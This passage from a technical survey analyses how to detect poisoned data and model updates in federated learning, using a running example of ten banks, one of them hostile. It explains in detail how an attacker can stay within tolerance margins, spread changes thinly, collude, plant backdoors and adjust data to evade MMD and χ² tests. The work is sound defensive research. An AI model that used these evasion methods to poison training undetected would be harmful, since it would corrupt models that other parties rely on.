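Subtracting Xⱼ and Yⱼ removes the squared difference expected from chance alone. The divisor fⱼ is computed from the other half of the records. It grows with the cell's total count, as in a two-sample χ² test, but when there are more records than cells, it also grows if the two counts are far apart. A large difference in one cell then adds to Z roughly in proportion to its size rather than its square.

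The new divisor helps an honest bank in a university city. Suppose 300 of its 10,000 records in each half are for young, single students who refused the offer, while the reference has 139 such records. This cell would add about 8,100 to the statistic with the usual divisor but about 1,900 with the new one, so a single unusual group is less likely to push the bank over the threshold.

The banks can run the test without knowing the margin in advance. Its threshold depends on e₂, the number of cells and the number of records, and becomes more tolerant as the number of records grows. It also includes a constant that Canonne and colleagues do not specify, so the banks would have to find a practical value by simulation.

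### The attacker gets the same margin

The margin also applies to a hostile bank. If the margin is 0.05 and the bank's real customers match the reference, it can alter 1,000 of its 20,000 records (5%) and be certain to stay within the margin. Those records make up 0.5% of the pooled records, and according to Rose and colleagues, stealthy attacks need less than 1%.

The bank may have even more room. If its real customers are on average two years younger than the reference and the margin for mean age is two years, it can raise its average by four years before it reaches the upper limit, for example by adding 20 years to the ages of 4,000 customers. Similarly, a bank that starts at one edge of a total variation margin of 0.05 may be able to alter 2,000 records.

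Making the margin smaller limits the attacker but excludes more honest banks. The banks can partly avoid this choice by allowing for the differences they expect and being stricter about the rest. Suppose half the customers of a seaside bank are over 60, compared with 30% in the reference:

| Group | Reference | Seaside bank |
|---|---|---|
| Over 60, accepted | 9% | 15% |
| Over 60, refused | 21% | 35% |
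| 60 or under, accepted | 10.5% | 7.5% |
| 60 or under, refused | 59.5% | 42.5% |

The total variation distance is 0.20, so a single margin wide enough for the seaside bank would let the hostile bank alter 4,000 records. But the seaside bank's customers behave normally for their age. In both columns, 30% of the over-60s and 15% of the others accepted the offer.

The banks could therefore use a wide margin for the age mix and a narrow one for the acceptance rate within each age group. With 10,000 customers over 60, the standard error of the seaside bank's acceptance rate in that group is less than half a percentage point, so a margin of two points is practical. A hostile bank with the same age mix could then change about 200 outcomes in one direction in each group, or 400 in total, before reaching the margin.

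This works only if honest banks have similar acceptance rates after adjusting for age. If one offers better terms, its customers will accept more often at every age, and the narrow margin will exclude it. The hostile bank can also put all its changed outcomes in one small subgroup, such as divorced customers over 60, or offset them with opposite changes elsewhere in the age group.

### Where the margin comes from

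To estimate how much honest files differ from each other, the banks could use records they collected before anyone proposed the joint training, when the hostile bank had less reason to falsify its data. They would measure each old file's distance from the others and subtract the part due to sampling error.

If the banks have to set the margin from the current files, they should base it on the median distance rather than the largest. A hostile bank could raise the largest distance by submitting a strange file, but the median is harder to manipulate as long as most banks are honest. Roughly half the honest banks will lie above the median, so the banks would have to use a multiple of it, as SLVR does for the norms of model updates. They should agree on the multiple before they see the distances, or they will be tempted to choose one that lets a favoured partner through.

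A margin does not distinguish real customers from invented ones. That requires checking records against outside evidence, such as signed contracts. *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries* (2025) studies tests that combine unverified records with a limited number of such checks. The usual approach is to verify records first and test only the genuine ones. If a share λ of the records is genuine and the test requires m genuine records, an expert has to check about m/λ records. For a file in which 95% of the records are genuine, the ten-cell test above would take roughly 1,330 checks, multiplied by the same unspecified constant.

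## Screening parties that send only model updates

In standard federated learning, the server has no dataset to compare with a reference. Each bank sends it one vector per round, which may contain a million parameter changes. Those changes can't be treated as a sample of records, because they all come from one training run and depend on each other. A bank's updates over 100 rounds are not an independent sample either, since each round starts from a different global model. In any one round, the server has only ten points, one from each bank, in a space that may have a million dimensions.

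With secure aggregation, the server can read only the sum of the parties' updates. Choi and colleagues point to attacks that reconstruct private training data when individual updates are readable. Most of the methods below still need to read each party's model.

Norm bounds limit the size of an update but not its effect. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (*FLARE*, 2022) note that two models with nearly the same parameters can behave very differently, so an attacker can stay close to the honest parameters and still change the predictions. Several newer methods therefore run each submitted model on inputs and compare how the models behave. These methods differ mainly in where the inputs come from.

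### A judge trained on public records

Carney, Dagher and colleagues (2025), in *FIDELIS*, use a public dataset for the same task. Their system has no central server. The parties do the screening themselves and record their models and votes on a blockchain. It works as follows:

1. Each party splits the public dataset into a training part and a test part.
2. It trains the starting model on the training part. For every batch of records, it computes nine statistics of the gradient: the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum, range, skewness, kurtosis, L1 norm and L2 norm.
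3. It summarises each statistic over all batches by its mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and range, which gives 9 × 5 = 45 numbers.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 to simulate other honest parties, then fits an *isolation forest* to the results. This method divides the data with random cuts and treats a point as unusual if a few cuts are enough to separate it from the rest.
5. All parties try out each other's forests on the public test part, which is clean, and vote in encrypted form for those that classify it as normal. The forest with the most votes becomes the judge.
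6. Each party trains the model on its private data and publishes the result.
7. Each party runs the public test records through every published model, computes the 45 numbers from the gradients without applying them, and gives them to the judge.
8. A model enters the average if more than half of the parties vote to accept it.

Carney and colleagues tested this on pictures of cats and dogs, with 50, 100 and 150 parties. A quarter of them were malicious and had relabelled dogs as cats in 35% of their data. From the sixth epoch (pass through the data) onwards, the judge caught about 95–100% of the malicious updates.

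They report false alarms only indirectly, through the F1 score, which was mostly between 70% and 75%:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of malicious updates caught, FN the number missed and FP the number of honest updates rejected. If the judge catches all 25 malicious parties out of 100, an F1 score of 75% means that it also rejects about 17 of the 75 honest ones, or 22%. Over the reported ranges, the false-alarm rate is between 19% and 29%. At that rate, the judge would leave out about two of the nine honest banks in every round.

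The rate would probably be higher for real banks. Every party in the experiment had 400 pictures of cats and 400 of dogs, and many of the pictures came from a shared pool, so the honest parties were much more alike than a bank in a seaside town and a bank in a university city would be. The attack was also crude, since each malicious party had relabelled 280 of its 400 dog pictures.

### Activations on random inputs

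A public dataset for the task may not exist, so *FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) uses random noise instead. In each round, the server generates 100 random inputs and runs them through every party's model and the current global model. For each model, it then averages each neuron's output, called its activation, over the 100 inputs.

The server then trains an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and tries to restore it, on the global model's activations. A party whose activations follow a different pattern will have a large reconstruction error. For a small update u, the change in the activations is approximately:

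change in activations ≈ J · u

where J contains the sensitivity of each activation to each parameter. Large changes to parameters that hardly affect the model's behaviour therefore count for little, while small changes to influential ones count for a lot.

The server rejects a party if its error exceeds:

τ = μ + λσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the parties' errors in that round, and λ is 2. Hallaji and colleagues plotted false alarms and missed attacks for λ = 1, 2 and 3. They chose 2 as a compromise, because a lower value rejected too many honest parties and a higher one missed too many attackers.

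They motivate the rule with Cantelli's inequality, under which at most 1/(1 + λ²) of any distribution can lie λ or more standard deviations above its mean. For λ = 2, applying this bound to the parties' own errors shows that the server always rejects fewer than a fifth of the parties, so it can reject at most one of the ten banks. Suppose two banks collude and both have an error of 10, while the other eight have an error of 0. The mean is 2, the standard deviation is 4 and the threshold is 10, so both colluders pass. With λ = 1, the server would reject them, but it would also reject one or two banks in a typical round with ten honest banks.

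Hallaji and colleagues simulated 50 parties, up to ten of them malicious, with uneven mixes of labels. With ten attackers, at least one must have passed the screening in every round. FedNIA still had the best overall accuracy of the methods they compared, but its lead over one method on backdoors and another on label flipping was not statistically significant. They also tried an adaptive attack, but the attackers did not know how the server's defence worked. They leave stronger adaptive attacks and extreme differences between parties to future work.

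### Comparing the models' internal representations

FLARE is closer to the tests for datasets because it uses MMD. The server keeps a small trusted sample, such as ten records from a trusted party, and runs it through every model. The server collects the outputs of the penultimate layer, the last one before the prediction, which gives ten vectors per model. For every pair of models, it then computes the MMD between their two sets of vectors.

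A party that is often among the others' nearest neighbours gets a high trust score, and one that is far from most of them gets a low score. The server adds the updates to the global model θ in proportion to these scores:

new θ = θ + Σᵢ Sᵢ · uᵢ

where Sᵢ is the trust score of party i and uᵢ its update. An honest bank with unusual customers would lose influence instead of being excluded outright. Like the voting in FIDELIS, the scoring works only if most parties are honest.

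On a dataset of clothing pictures, Wang and colleagues found that representations from poisoned models formed separate clusters, even though the attackers had kept their models' parameters close to those of honest models. They report that FLARE lowered attackers' success rates more than earlier defences did. In a longer journal version of *FLARE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues added a case study on an object detector and found that other deep layers also contain information about poisoning.

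The MMD here measures how differently two models represent the same ten records, not how their training data differ. If the hostile bank has planted a backdoor for widowed students aged 83, the ten trusted customers are unlikely to include such a person. FLARE can then detect the backdoor only if planting it also changed how the model represents ordinary customers.

The FedCC method needs no trusted records because it compares each party's representations with those of the global model. But according to *PenTiDef* (2026), these representations may be unstable when the parties' data differ.

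### Testing the model on other parties' data

The other parties hold the most relevant test records. Wang and colleagues mention a scheme in which some of these parties test the new global model on their own data and vote on whether to accept it. The scheme works with secure aggregation because the server needs only the sum of the updates, but a rejection doesn't show whose update was bad.

SLVR tests each update separately and keeps the updates and the test records hidden in MPC. Choi and colleagues compared it with four simpler checks, using 100 parties with uneven data. Ten of the parties were malicious and adapted their updates to the defence in use. The table shows the accuracy of the global model after 500 rounds on four image datasets.

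| Check | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bound from the median update | 88.3% | 70.9% | 19.8% | 21.8% |
| Norm bound from public data | 45.4% | 58.3% | 18.9% | 12.2% |
| Distance from an update trained on public data | 96.5% | 79.8% | 30.8% | 29.1% |
| Direction compared with the last global update | 86.3% | 71.4% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
| SLVR | 97.4% | 83.0% | 83.6% | 73.3% |

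The five checks were mostly within two or three percentage points of each other under three standard attacks that were not adapted to the defence. The norm bounds would have looked nearly as good as SLVR if the comparison had included only those attacks.

Malicious parties can also sit on the committees whose data SLVR uses for testing. Choi and colleagues therefore let these parties give every malicious update the highest possible score and every honest update the lowest. No false test records could help the attackers more, so in this respect the experiment was harsher than a real attack.

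The attackers were trying to ruin the whole model, and measuring accuracy is a good way to detect that. Accuracy is much less useful against the hostile bank's attack on divorced, retired customers, 30% of whom accept the offer. A model that predicts the likelier outcome for each customer already predicts that they will refuse, so its accuracy stays the same if poisoning moves their predicted probability of accepting close to zero. Choi and colleagues also tested a version that scores the model's confidence, which could in principle detect this change. However, the group makes up only 2% of customers, so a small test sample might contain none of them.

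### What cannot be recovered from an update

Suppose the global model predicts that 30% of customers over 60 and 15% of the others will accept, and that it uses no feature except this age group. Two banks each take one training step on their 20,000 records:

| | Honest bank | Hostile bank |
|---|---|---|
| Customers over 60 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Acceptances the model predicts among them | 3,000 | 900 |
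| Acceptances in the file | 3,150 | 1,050 |
| Acceptance rate over 60 | 31.5% | 35% |
| Acceptance rate at 60 or under | 15% | 15% |

In logistic regression, the gradient is the sum of (q − y)x over all records. Here, it depends only on the number of acceptances beyond what the model predicts. That number is 150 for both banks, so they send the same update. A test of the data that allows a margin of two percentage points within each age group would accept the honest bank and reject the hostile one, but no test of the updates can tell them apart.

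The two updates also have the same effect on the model in that round, so accepting the hostile one does no more immediate harm than accepting the honest one. But the server can't tell which bank invented acceptances and which has many older customers, so if it rejects such updates, it rejects the honest bank's too.

Honest updates may look very different from each other, especially late in training. Once the global model has stopped changing, the updates must add up to zero. If ten updates have the same length and add up to zero, the average cosine between two of them is −1/9, so on average they point slightly away from each other. Each honest bank's update then shifts the model to fit its own customers, and the bank with the most unusual customers sends the largest update. A test based on the assumption that honest updates point in similar directions will flag that bank first.

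These differences also make an attacker harder to detect. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the MinMax attack, in which the attacker pushes its update in a harmful direction but keeps it closer to every honest update than the two most distant honest updates are to each other. The attacker can therefore push its update further when the honest banks' updates differ more.

In *FedREDefense* (2024), Xie, Fang and Gong test each update on its own instead of comparing parties. The server tries to reconstruct the update as the result of genuine training and treats a large error as a sign of manipulation. They report that this works even if the parties' data differ greatly and many parties are malicious. The method is suited to catching a party that makes up its numbers. But a bank that flips its labels and then trains normally would probably pass, because its update also comes from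 genuine training.

### Seventeen defences on uneven data

The inventors of most of these methods tested them against attacks they chose themselves. Zhang and colleagues instead ran 17 established defences against 15 attacks under the same conditions, but did not include FIDELIS, FedNIA, FLARE or SLVR. They used two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two training algorithms, and divided the data among the parties either evenly or with different mixes of labels.

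The table shows some of their results for handwritten digits when the parties send an update after every training step. Each figure is the average accuracy of the global model under attacks that manipulate updates.

| Defence | How it works | Even data | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain average | 71.2% | 47.0% |
| Krum | Keeps only the update closest to its neighbours | 70.4% | 45.5% |
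| Median | Takes the median of each parameter | 91.9% | 52.3% |
| FLAME | Groups updates by direction, limits their size and adds noise | 94.4% | 55.0% |
| DnC | Removes updates that stand out along the main direction of variation | 95.1% | 66.1% |
| FLTrust | Compares each update with one trained on clean data | 95.4% | 88.3% |

Without an attack, average accuracy on the uneven data was still 93.7%, so the uneven data alone do not explain the drop. In this setting, 8 of the 17 defences did worse than plain averaging. Averaged across both image datasets and both algorithms, FLTrust kept about 80% accuracy on uneven data, while the next best methods reached about 66%.

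Defences against poisoned data also did worse when the data were uneven. Zhang and colleagues scored them by adding the share of normal accuracy that remained to the share of targeted attacks that failed, so a perfect defence would score 2. The best methods scored about 1.8 on even data and 1.6 on uneven data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there are almost no robust defences for uneven data.

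These scores measure the finished model's performance, not how many attackers or honest parties each defence rejected. A defence can keep accuracy high while excluding the same honest bank in every round, particularly if the test data contain few customers like that bank's. The parties also differed only in their labels. Zhang and colleagues say research has paid little attention to differences in features, such as the seaside bank's age mix.

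FLTrust did best because it has a reference. The server trains on a small clean dataset of its own to get an update g₀, and gives each party's update g a trust score:

S = max(0, g · g₀ / (‖g‖ ‖g₀‖))

FLTrust scores each party's update by the cosine of the angle between it and the server's own update, with negative values set to 0. The server also rescales every update to the length of its own, then takes the average weighted by the scores. Unlike the methods that compare parties with each other, FLTrust does not need most parties to be honest. However, Zhang and colleagues gave the server data from the same distribution as the parties' data. The ten banks could use the auditor's 2,000 checked customers, but if these came mostly from cities, the seaside bank would lose influence even if it were honest.

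### When to ask for more than updates

The banks could keep training locally and also prove a few statistics about their files, such as the acceptance rate in each age group. If the proofs revealed only whether each rate was within its margin, they would disclose little about the files. In the example of the 150 extra acceptances, these tests would distinguish the two banks. The added computation would be modest, because the banks would run the tests only once, before training, whereas SLVR has to repeat its checks in every round.

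Proven statistics are most useful against accidents. A bank that had accidentally shifted its outcome column would find out before training, and the seaside bank could show that its unusual updates have an innocent explanation. The statistics offer little protection against the hostile bank, because it can prove them about one file and send an update that didn't come from that file.

Loading the data into MPC closes that gap and stops the hostile bank from adapting its contribution each round. The main drawback is that training on hidden data is slow. For ten banks with five columns of data and a simple model, the slower training is probably worth accepting, since a wrong model would affect all of them.

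Training a large image or language model with secure multi-party computation may be impractical. The parties would then do better to assemble a trusted sample that represents all of them and use it to check each update. With millions of phones, even that sample is hard to assemble, but each phone has so little influence that bounding the norm of its update may be enough unless an attacker controls many phones.

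## Poisoned data that stays statistically close to honest data

Poisoned data can pass every distributional test. In the HOLMES paper, Chang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can corrupt a model with data "practically indistinguishable from the honest ones". In their conference talk slides, they write that distribution testing cannot detect input poisoning, which they define as small perturbations to inputs. They add that such attacks are ineffective in some settings, such as federated learning.

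Poisoned data can pass a distributional test because the test is too coarse to detect the change, because the change is spread too thinly to distinguish from chance variation, or because the attacker has adjusted the data to the test. More records help when the change is spread thinly, but not when the test is too coarse.

### Changes inside a bucket

Suppose 4,000 of a bank's customers are in their forties, and the younger ones accept the offer more often than the older ones. The altered file reverses this pattern.

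| Age | Honest file: accepted | Honest file: refused | Altered file: accepted | Altered file: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–44 | 600 | 1,400 | 200 | 1,800 |
| 45–49 | 200 | 1,800 | 600 | 1,400 |
| **40–49** | 800 | 3,200 | 800 | 3,200 |

A χ² test with ten-year buckets uses only the bottom row, which is the same in both files, so its statistic is also the same and would be even with ten times as many records. But a model that uses exact ages could learn the wrong relationship between age and outcome. With five-year buckets, the change would add about 1,270 to the statistic.

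Finer buckets take more data because the number of records an identity test needs grows with the square root of the number of cells. Halving the width of the age buckets doubles the number of cells and takes about 1.4 times as many records. Halving the bucket width for four numerical features creates 16 times as many cells and takes four times as many records.

The bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel has an effect similar to bucketing. With a bandwidth of 15 years, two customers whose ages differ by one year have a similarity of 0.998. Changing customers' ages by one year therefore changes MMD only slightly.

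Sometimes a simpler test, such as a t-test on the mean, catches a change that a histogram misses. For example, an honest bank might round every age down to the start of the decade, so that 47 becomes 40. The counts in ten-year buckets stay the same, although the distribution over single years may have shifted by a total variation distance of 0.9. The mean age falls by about 4.5 years, or 40 standard errors, so the t-test rejects the file.

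Distributional tests cannot detect changes confined to columns they do not cover. The telemarketing data in the HOLMES experiments have 21 columns. Chang and colleagues ran distributional tests on five of them and only range checks on the other 16. None of the distributional tests included the outcome of the call. The 21 columns form 5,985 groups of four, and Chang and colleagues tested one of them. They know of no systematic way to work out which tests an application needs, with or without privacy constraints.

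### Two hundred altered records

Suppose the hostile bank alters 200 of its 20,000 records. The other banks compare its file with a public reference, using the 72-cell table that includes the outcome. For an honest file, Pearson's statistic averages 71 with a standard deviation of about 12, and the test rejects a file at the 0.05 level if the statistic exceeds 92.

If all 200 records land in one rare cell where the reference predicts 10 customers, that cell holds about 210. This adds roughly 200²/10 = 4,000 to the statistic, and the file fails the test. The unnormalised statistic that HOLMES uses would rise by about 200² = 40,000, more than twice its average for an honest file.

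If the 200 records instead fall into the cells in the same proportions as honest data, the rare cell gets a tenth of a record on average, and the expected statistic does not change. Random records that also matched honest data inside every cell and in every untested column would be as good as real ones for training, so a harmful file has to differ from honest data somewhere.

An attacker who cannot put the difference out of the test's reach can still make it small in every cell. Suppose the cells that hold half the customers each gain 2%, and the rest each lose 2%. This also takes 200 altered records but adds only 8 to the statistic. In general, changes that shift a file of N records by a total variation distance TV add at least:

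4 · N · TV²

Here, that is 4 × 20,000 × 0.01² = 8. The crowded cell shifts the file by the same distance but adds 500 times as much.

The protection from thin spreading runs out quickly as the number of altered records grows:

| Records altered, with equal percentage changes | Added to the statistic | Chance of rejection at the 0.05 level | Chance of rejection at the level corrected for 200 tests |
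|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 17% | under 1% |
| 400 | 32 | 75% | 15% |
| 600 | 72 | over 99% | 87% |
| 800 | 128 | over 99% | over 99% |

These figures are for a test with no tolerance margin, which would also reject many honest banks.

Because the formula squares the distance, an attacker is harder to detect when the changes are divided among several files. If two colluding banks alter 100 records each, the statistic for each file rises by only 2. Testing all ten files as one pool weakens detection further, since 200 altered records among 200,000 add only 0.8. The statistic also rises by only about 0.8 if the banks save time by testing a random 2,000 of the hostile bank's records. Testing each file separately and in full works better.

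Spreading the poison thinly also limits the attacker. The hostile bank has 400 divorced, retired customers, so a 2% change in that group amounts to about eight records. To have much effect on what the model learns about the group, the bank has to make a larger change there, which is easier to detect.

### Adjusting the data to the test

Xu and colleagues studied an attacker who starts with a sample that a test would reject and changes every record slightly until the test accepts the sample. The attacker can change each feature by at most a fixed amount c.

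That limit also restricts how far MMD can move. With d features, a record can move a distance of at most c√d. Suppose the similarity of two records changes by at most L for each unit that one of them moves. The average similarity within the attacker's file can then change by 2Lc√d. The average similarity between the file and the reference can change by Lc√d, and it counts twice in the formula for MMD². In total, MMD² changes by at most:

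4Lc√d

If the rejection threshold stays the same, the attacker cannot hide a file whose MMD² exceeds it by more than this amount.

Xu and colleagues state a bound that has the same factors but also shrinks as the number of records grows. This bound can't hold for every small change, because if the attacker shifts every value in its file by c in the same direction, the effect on MMD² need not shrink as the file grows. More records therefore do not by themselves limit the attacker as their formula implies.

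A modest change in MMD² can make a large difference to the test's power, which for large samples is approximately:

power ≈ Φ(√n · MMD² / σ − r / (√n · σ))

Here n is the number of records in each sample, σ measures the sampling variation of MMD², r sets the rejection threshold, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value lies below z. The attack searches for small changes to the records that reduce MMD²/σ. To get past several tests at once, it reduces a weighted sum of their ratios.

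Xu and colleagues also prove that a test's guaranteed minimum power falls as c grows. This does not show that the actual power falls, so the experiments matter more here than the theorem.

They attacked six tests: MMD with a Gaussian kernel, MMD with a deep kernel, two classifier tests, and two tests that compare smoothed averages at selected points or frequencies. They used two simulated datasets, particle physics measurements (Higgs), and two sets of images. The samples had 100 to 5,000 records, and c was 0.05, except for CIFAR-10, where it was about 0.03.

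| Data | Deep kernel, no attack | Deep kernel, attacked | All six tests, no attack | All six tests, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blob (simulated) | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Gaussian mixture (simulated) | 1.00 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Higgs | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| MNIST | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

The figures are the tests' power at a significance level of 0.05. On the Higgs data, the deep kernel's power fell below 0.05, the highest rate at which the test may reject honest data.

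The combined result counts as a rejection if any of the six tests rejects. This rule overstates how well the tests detect poisoning, because six tests at the 0.05 level can together wrongly reject up to 30% of honest files. A power of 0.21 on MNIST is therefore hardly evidence of detection.

The changes were also hard to see. In one example, tests that could tell cat pictures from dog pictures accepted the two sets as coming from the same distribution after the attack, even though people could barely tell the altered pictures from the originals.

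When Xu and colleagues increased the MNIST samples from 100 to 500 images, the power of the combined tests under attack rose but stayed far below their power without an attack. On a simulated mixture with 5 to 25 features, the power under attack fell as the number of features grew, then rose again beyond about 15. Xu and colleagues suspect that they weighted the six tests badly in the larger cases.

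### Training the test on attacked data

Distributional tests can detect small changes. The better kernels in Gao and colleagues' experiments detected ordinary adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. The attacker studied by Xu and colleagues tries to fool the test instead. The statement in the HOLMES slides fits the simple tests in that system but is too broad for distributional tests in general.

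Xu and colleagues also tried to make the deep kernel more robust. At each training step, they altered one of the two samples to make the difference harder to detect, then adjusted the kernel to detect it again. The results varied greatly:

| Data | Retrained kernel, no attack | Retrained kernel, attacked | All seven tests, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blob (simulated) | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| Gaussian mixture (simulated) | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
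| Higgs | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| MNIST | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The retrained kernel kept almost all its power on the images, but on the Higgs data it missed nearly half of the real differences even without an attack. Xu and colleagues suggest that the altered training samples may have become too similar to the reference for the kernel to learn from. They also think that robust training needs more data than they used.

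The good results on images were against an attack that had to evade the retrained kernel and the six other tests at the same time. An attack aimed only at the retrained kernel might do better.

All the attacks in the tables were white-box, so the attacker knew even the kernel's parameters. The hostile bank would know less if every bank had to load its file before the tester trained the kernel. Keeping the kernel secret may not be enough, however, since Xu and colleagues report that their attacks also transfer between tests.

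The form of the ten banks' data is another obstacle to such an attack. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can't make a small change to a category such as whether a customer is retired. Of the five columns in the example, only age allows small numerical changes. The attack is a more direct concern for scans, sensor readings or large amounts of transaction data.

Xu and colleagues show that an attacker can hide a difference between two datasets. They did not train a model on the altered samples, so their results do not show that poison would still work after the attacker alters the records to hide it.

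### An attack on any training method

Some limits apply no matter how the parties test or train. *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2019) defines a *(k, p)-poisoning attack*, in which the attacker controls k of m parties. The attacker may draw each record these parties supply from any distribution within total variation distance p of the honest one. It controls these records completely when p = 1 and not at all when p = 0.

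Let μ be the probability that training ends in some bad outcome when everyone is honest. The outcome could be a wrong prediction for one particular customer or a high error rate overall. The probability depends on chance because the parties' records are random samples. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that there is always a (k, p)-poisoning attack that raises the probability from μ to at least:

μ^(1 − p·k/m)

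For a fixed μ between 0 and 1, the increase is at least proportional to p·k/m. If half the parties are corrupt and p = 1, an outcome with a probability of 1% becomes one with a probability of 10%. For one bank in ten, the formula gives:

| Probability without an attack | With p = 1 | With p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 1.02% |
| 5% | 6.7% | 5.08% |
| 50% | 53.6% | 50.2% |

A single bank's guaranteed gain is small, particularly if a tolerance margin limits p to 0.05. But these figures are lower bounds on what the best attack can achieve against any training method. Attacks on specific methods can achieve more, as Mahloujifar and colleagues point out.

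The attack in their proof uses *rejection sampling*. Before submitting a record, the attacker draws one from the honest distribution and simulates the rest of the training. If the simulation produces a bad outcome, the attacker submits the record. Otherwise, the attacker draws another and repeats the simulation. Every submitted record is one that an honest party could have supplied, and if the honest data have correct labels, so do the poisoned data.

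To see what this means for testing, suppose the hostile bank controls all its records and submits its file before the others. The attack then amounts to drawing whole honest files and simulating the training until one ends badly. The bank submits what looks like an honest file with unlucky contents. If a test rejects honest files with probability α, it can reject such a file with a probability of at most:

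α / μ

For a bad outcome with a probability of 5% and the corrected significance level of 0.00025, the limit is 0.5%. It applies to every test with that false-alarm rate, no matter how fine its buckets or how good its kernel. It assumes that the bank draws from the same honest distribution for which the testers set the false-alarm rate.

The distance p applies to each record separately. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that a collection of records can be far from honest data as a whole even if the distribution of each record stays within p. For example, a good test without a margin may well detect a file in which 5% of the records come from a different distribution.

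The theorem also has conditions that make it less alarming in practice:

- It needs a bad outcome that already happens by chance. If μ is 0, the formula gives 0 after the attack too.
- The proof averages over all possible choices of k parties. With k = 1, it shows that at least one of the ten banks could achieve the stated increase, but that need not be the hostile one.
- The attacker needs to sample from every party's distribution and simulate the training repeatedly. If μ is 5%, it needs 20 simulated runs on average for the first record alone.

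Mahloujifar and colleagues defend the sampling assumption by comparing it with cryptography, where security is also defined against an attacker who has everything that might leak. A participating bank could learn something about the other banks' customers over time, though perhaps not enough to simulate their files well.

### Learning from files that may be false

Chang and colleagues suggest combining HOLMES with robust statistics, methods designed to give a reasonable answer even if part of the data is corrupt. These methods don't have to identify the bad files. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, worked out how accurate such methods can be when the data arrive in batches from different parties.

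The aim is to learn the proportions in a table, such as the 72-cell table of customers and outcomes. Each party supplies n records. A fraction ε of the parties is malicious and may submit anything, even data chosen after seeing all the honest files. The honest parties' distributions each lie within a total variation distance η of the true one. Converted to total variation distance, Qiao and Valiant's result is that no method can guarantee, with a probability above one half, an error below:

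η + ε / √(8n)

This remains true even with an unlimited number of parties.

If all honest banks have identical distributions, η is 0. With one hostile bank in ten and 20,000 records per bank, the limit is 0.1/400 = 0.00025, which corresponds to 50 of the 200,000 pooled records. Without screening, the hostile bank could shift the pool by up to 0.1, or 20,000 records.

The acceptance rate illustrates where the square root comes from. If 20% of customers accept the offer, the rate in an honest file of 20,000 records has a standard error of 0.28 percentage points. A hostile file whose rate is off by several points stands out from the other nine. If its rate is off by no more than one standard error, the file doesn't stand out, but it moves the average of the ten rates by at most 0.028 points. With four times as many records per bank, the standard error and this maximum shift would both halve.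 Larger files therefore reduce how far an attacker can move the average undetected, provided that the defenders use the fact that all the records in a file come from the same bank.

Qiao and Valiant also describe a method with error of order η + ε/√n, so the limit is correct up to a constant factor. The method estimates the probability of every set of cells and then looks for a distribution that fits all the estimates. A table with 72 cells has 2⁷² such sets, far too many to estimate.

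Their guarantee does not cover the ten banks anyway. It requires fewer than one malicious party in 900 and a number of parties on the order of:

(D + n) / ε²

where D is the number of cells. Even for phones with 100 records each, of which one in 1,000 is malicious, this gives 172 million phones, times an unspecified constant. Qiao and Valiant say the limit of one in 900 could be relaxed slightly, but a tenth is a long way from that. For the banks, 0.00025 is a floor under the error and not an accuracy they can expect to reach.

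The result is reassuring only if the honest parties are very similar. If their distributions are up to 0.05 away from the true one, the limit becomes 0.05025, and nearly all of it comes from η, a part that larger files or fewer attackers don't reduce.

Suppose honest banks' true acceptance rates differ from the average by up to five percentage points because their customers differ. A hostile file with a rate five points from the average now looks like it came from another honest bank, and it moves the average of the ten rates by half a point instead of 0.028. Collecting more records makes each bank's rate more precise, but an unusual honest rate and an invented one are still equally far from the average.

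The attacker causes only part of the η in the formula. The term arises partly because Qiao and Valiant want to recover one true distribution, and honest banks that all deviate from it in the same direction would mislead any method. If the ten banks only want a model that fits their own customers, the honest banks' differences are not errors, and the relevant measure is how far the hostile file moves the pool. A hostile file within 0.05 of the true distribution lies at most 0.10 from the average of the nine honest files, so it shifts the pool by at most 0.01. That still corresponds to 2,000 pooled records, 40 times the floor for identical banks.

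The banks can reduce η by comparing similar customers. If they compare acceptance rates within age groups, the seaside bank's η is 0, and a hostile bank would have to hide its changes within sampling error or in features that the comparison leaves out.

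## How much harm undetected poison does

Since a hostile bank can get some poison past any test, the other banks need to know how much damage that poison can do. Chang and colleagues remark in their slides that small perturbations do little harm in settings such as federated learning, citing *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021). Other researchers have done serious damage with very little poison, in one case 250 documents. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different kinds of harm.

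### A million hostile phones

Shejwalkar and colleagues objected that earlier studies assumed the attacker controlled 20–50% of the clients. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would take 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical limit at 0.1% of clients for an attacker who can only feed devices false data, and at 0.01% for one who breaks into the devices and rewrites their updates. For the keyboard, those limits still amount to a million phones and 100,000 phones.

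They studied only untargeted attacks. In their data poisoning attack, hostile clients flip labels, and the attacker chooses how many to flip based on the defence. Flipping more labels makes the update larger and more harmful, but some defences discard updates that stand out. In their model poisoning attack, the clients train the model to increase its loss on good data, then scale the update to do as much damage as the defence allows.

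With plain averaging and no defence, the accuracy of the global model was:

| Dataset | Clients | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
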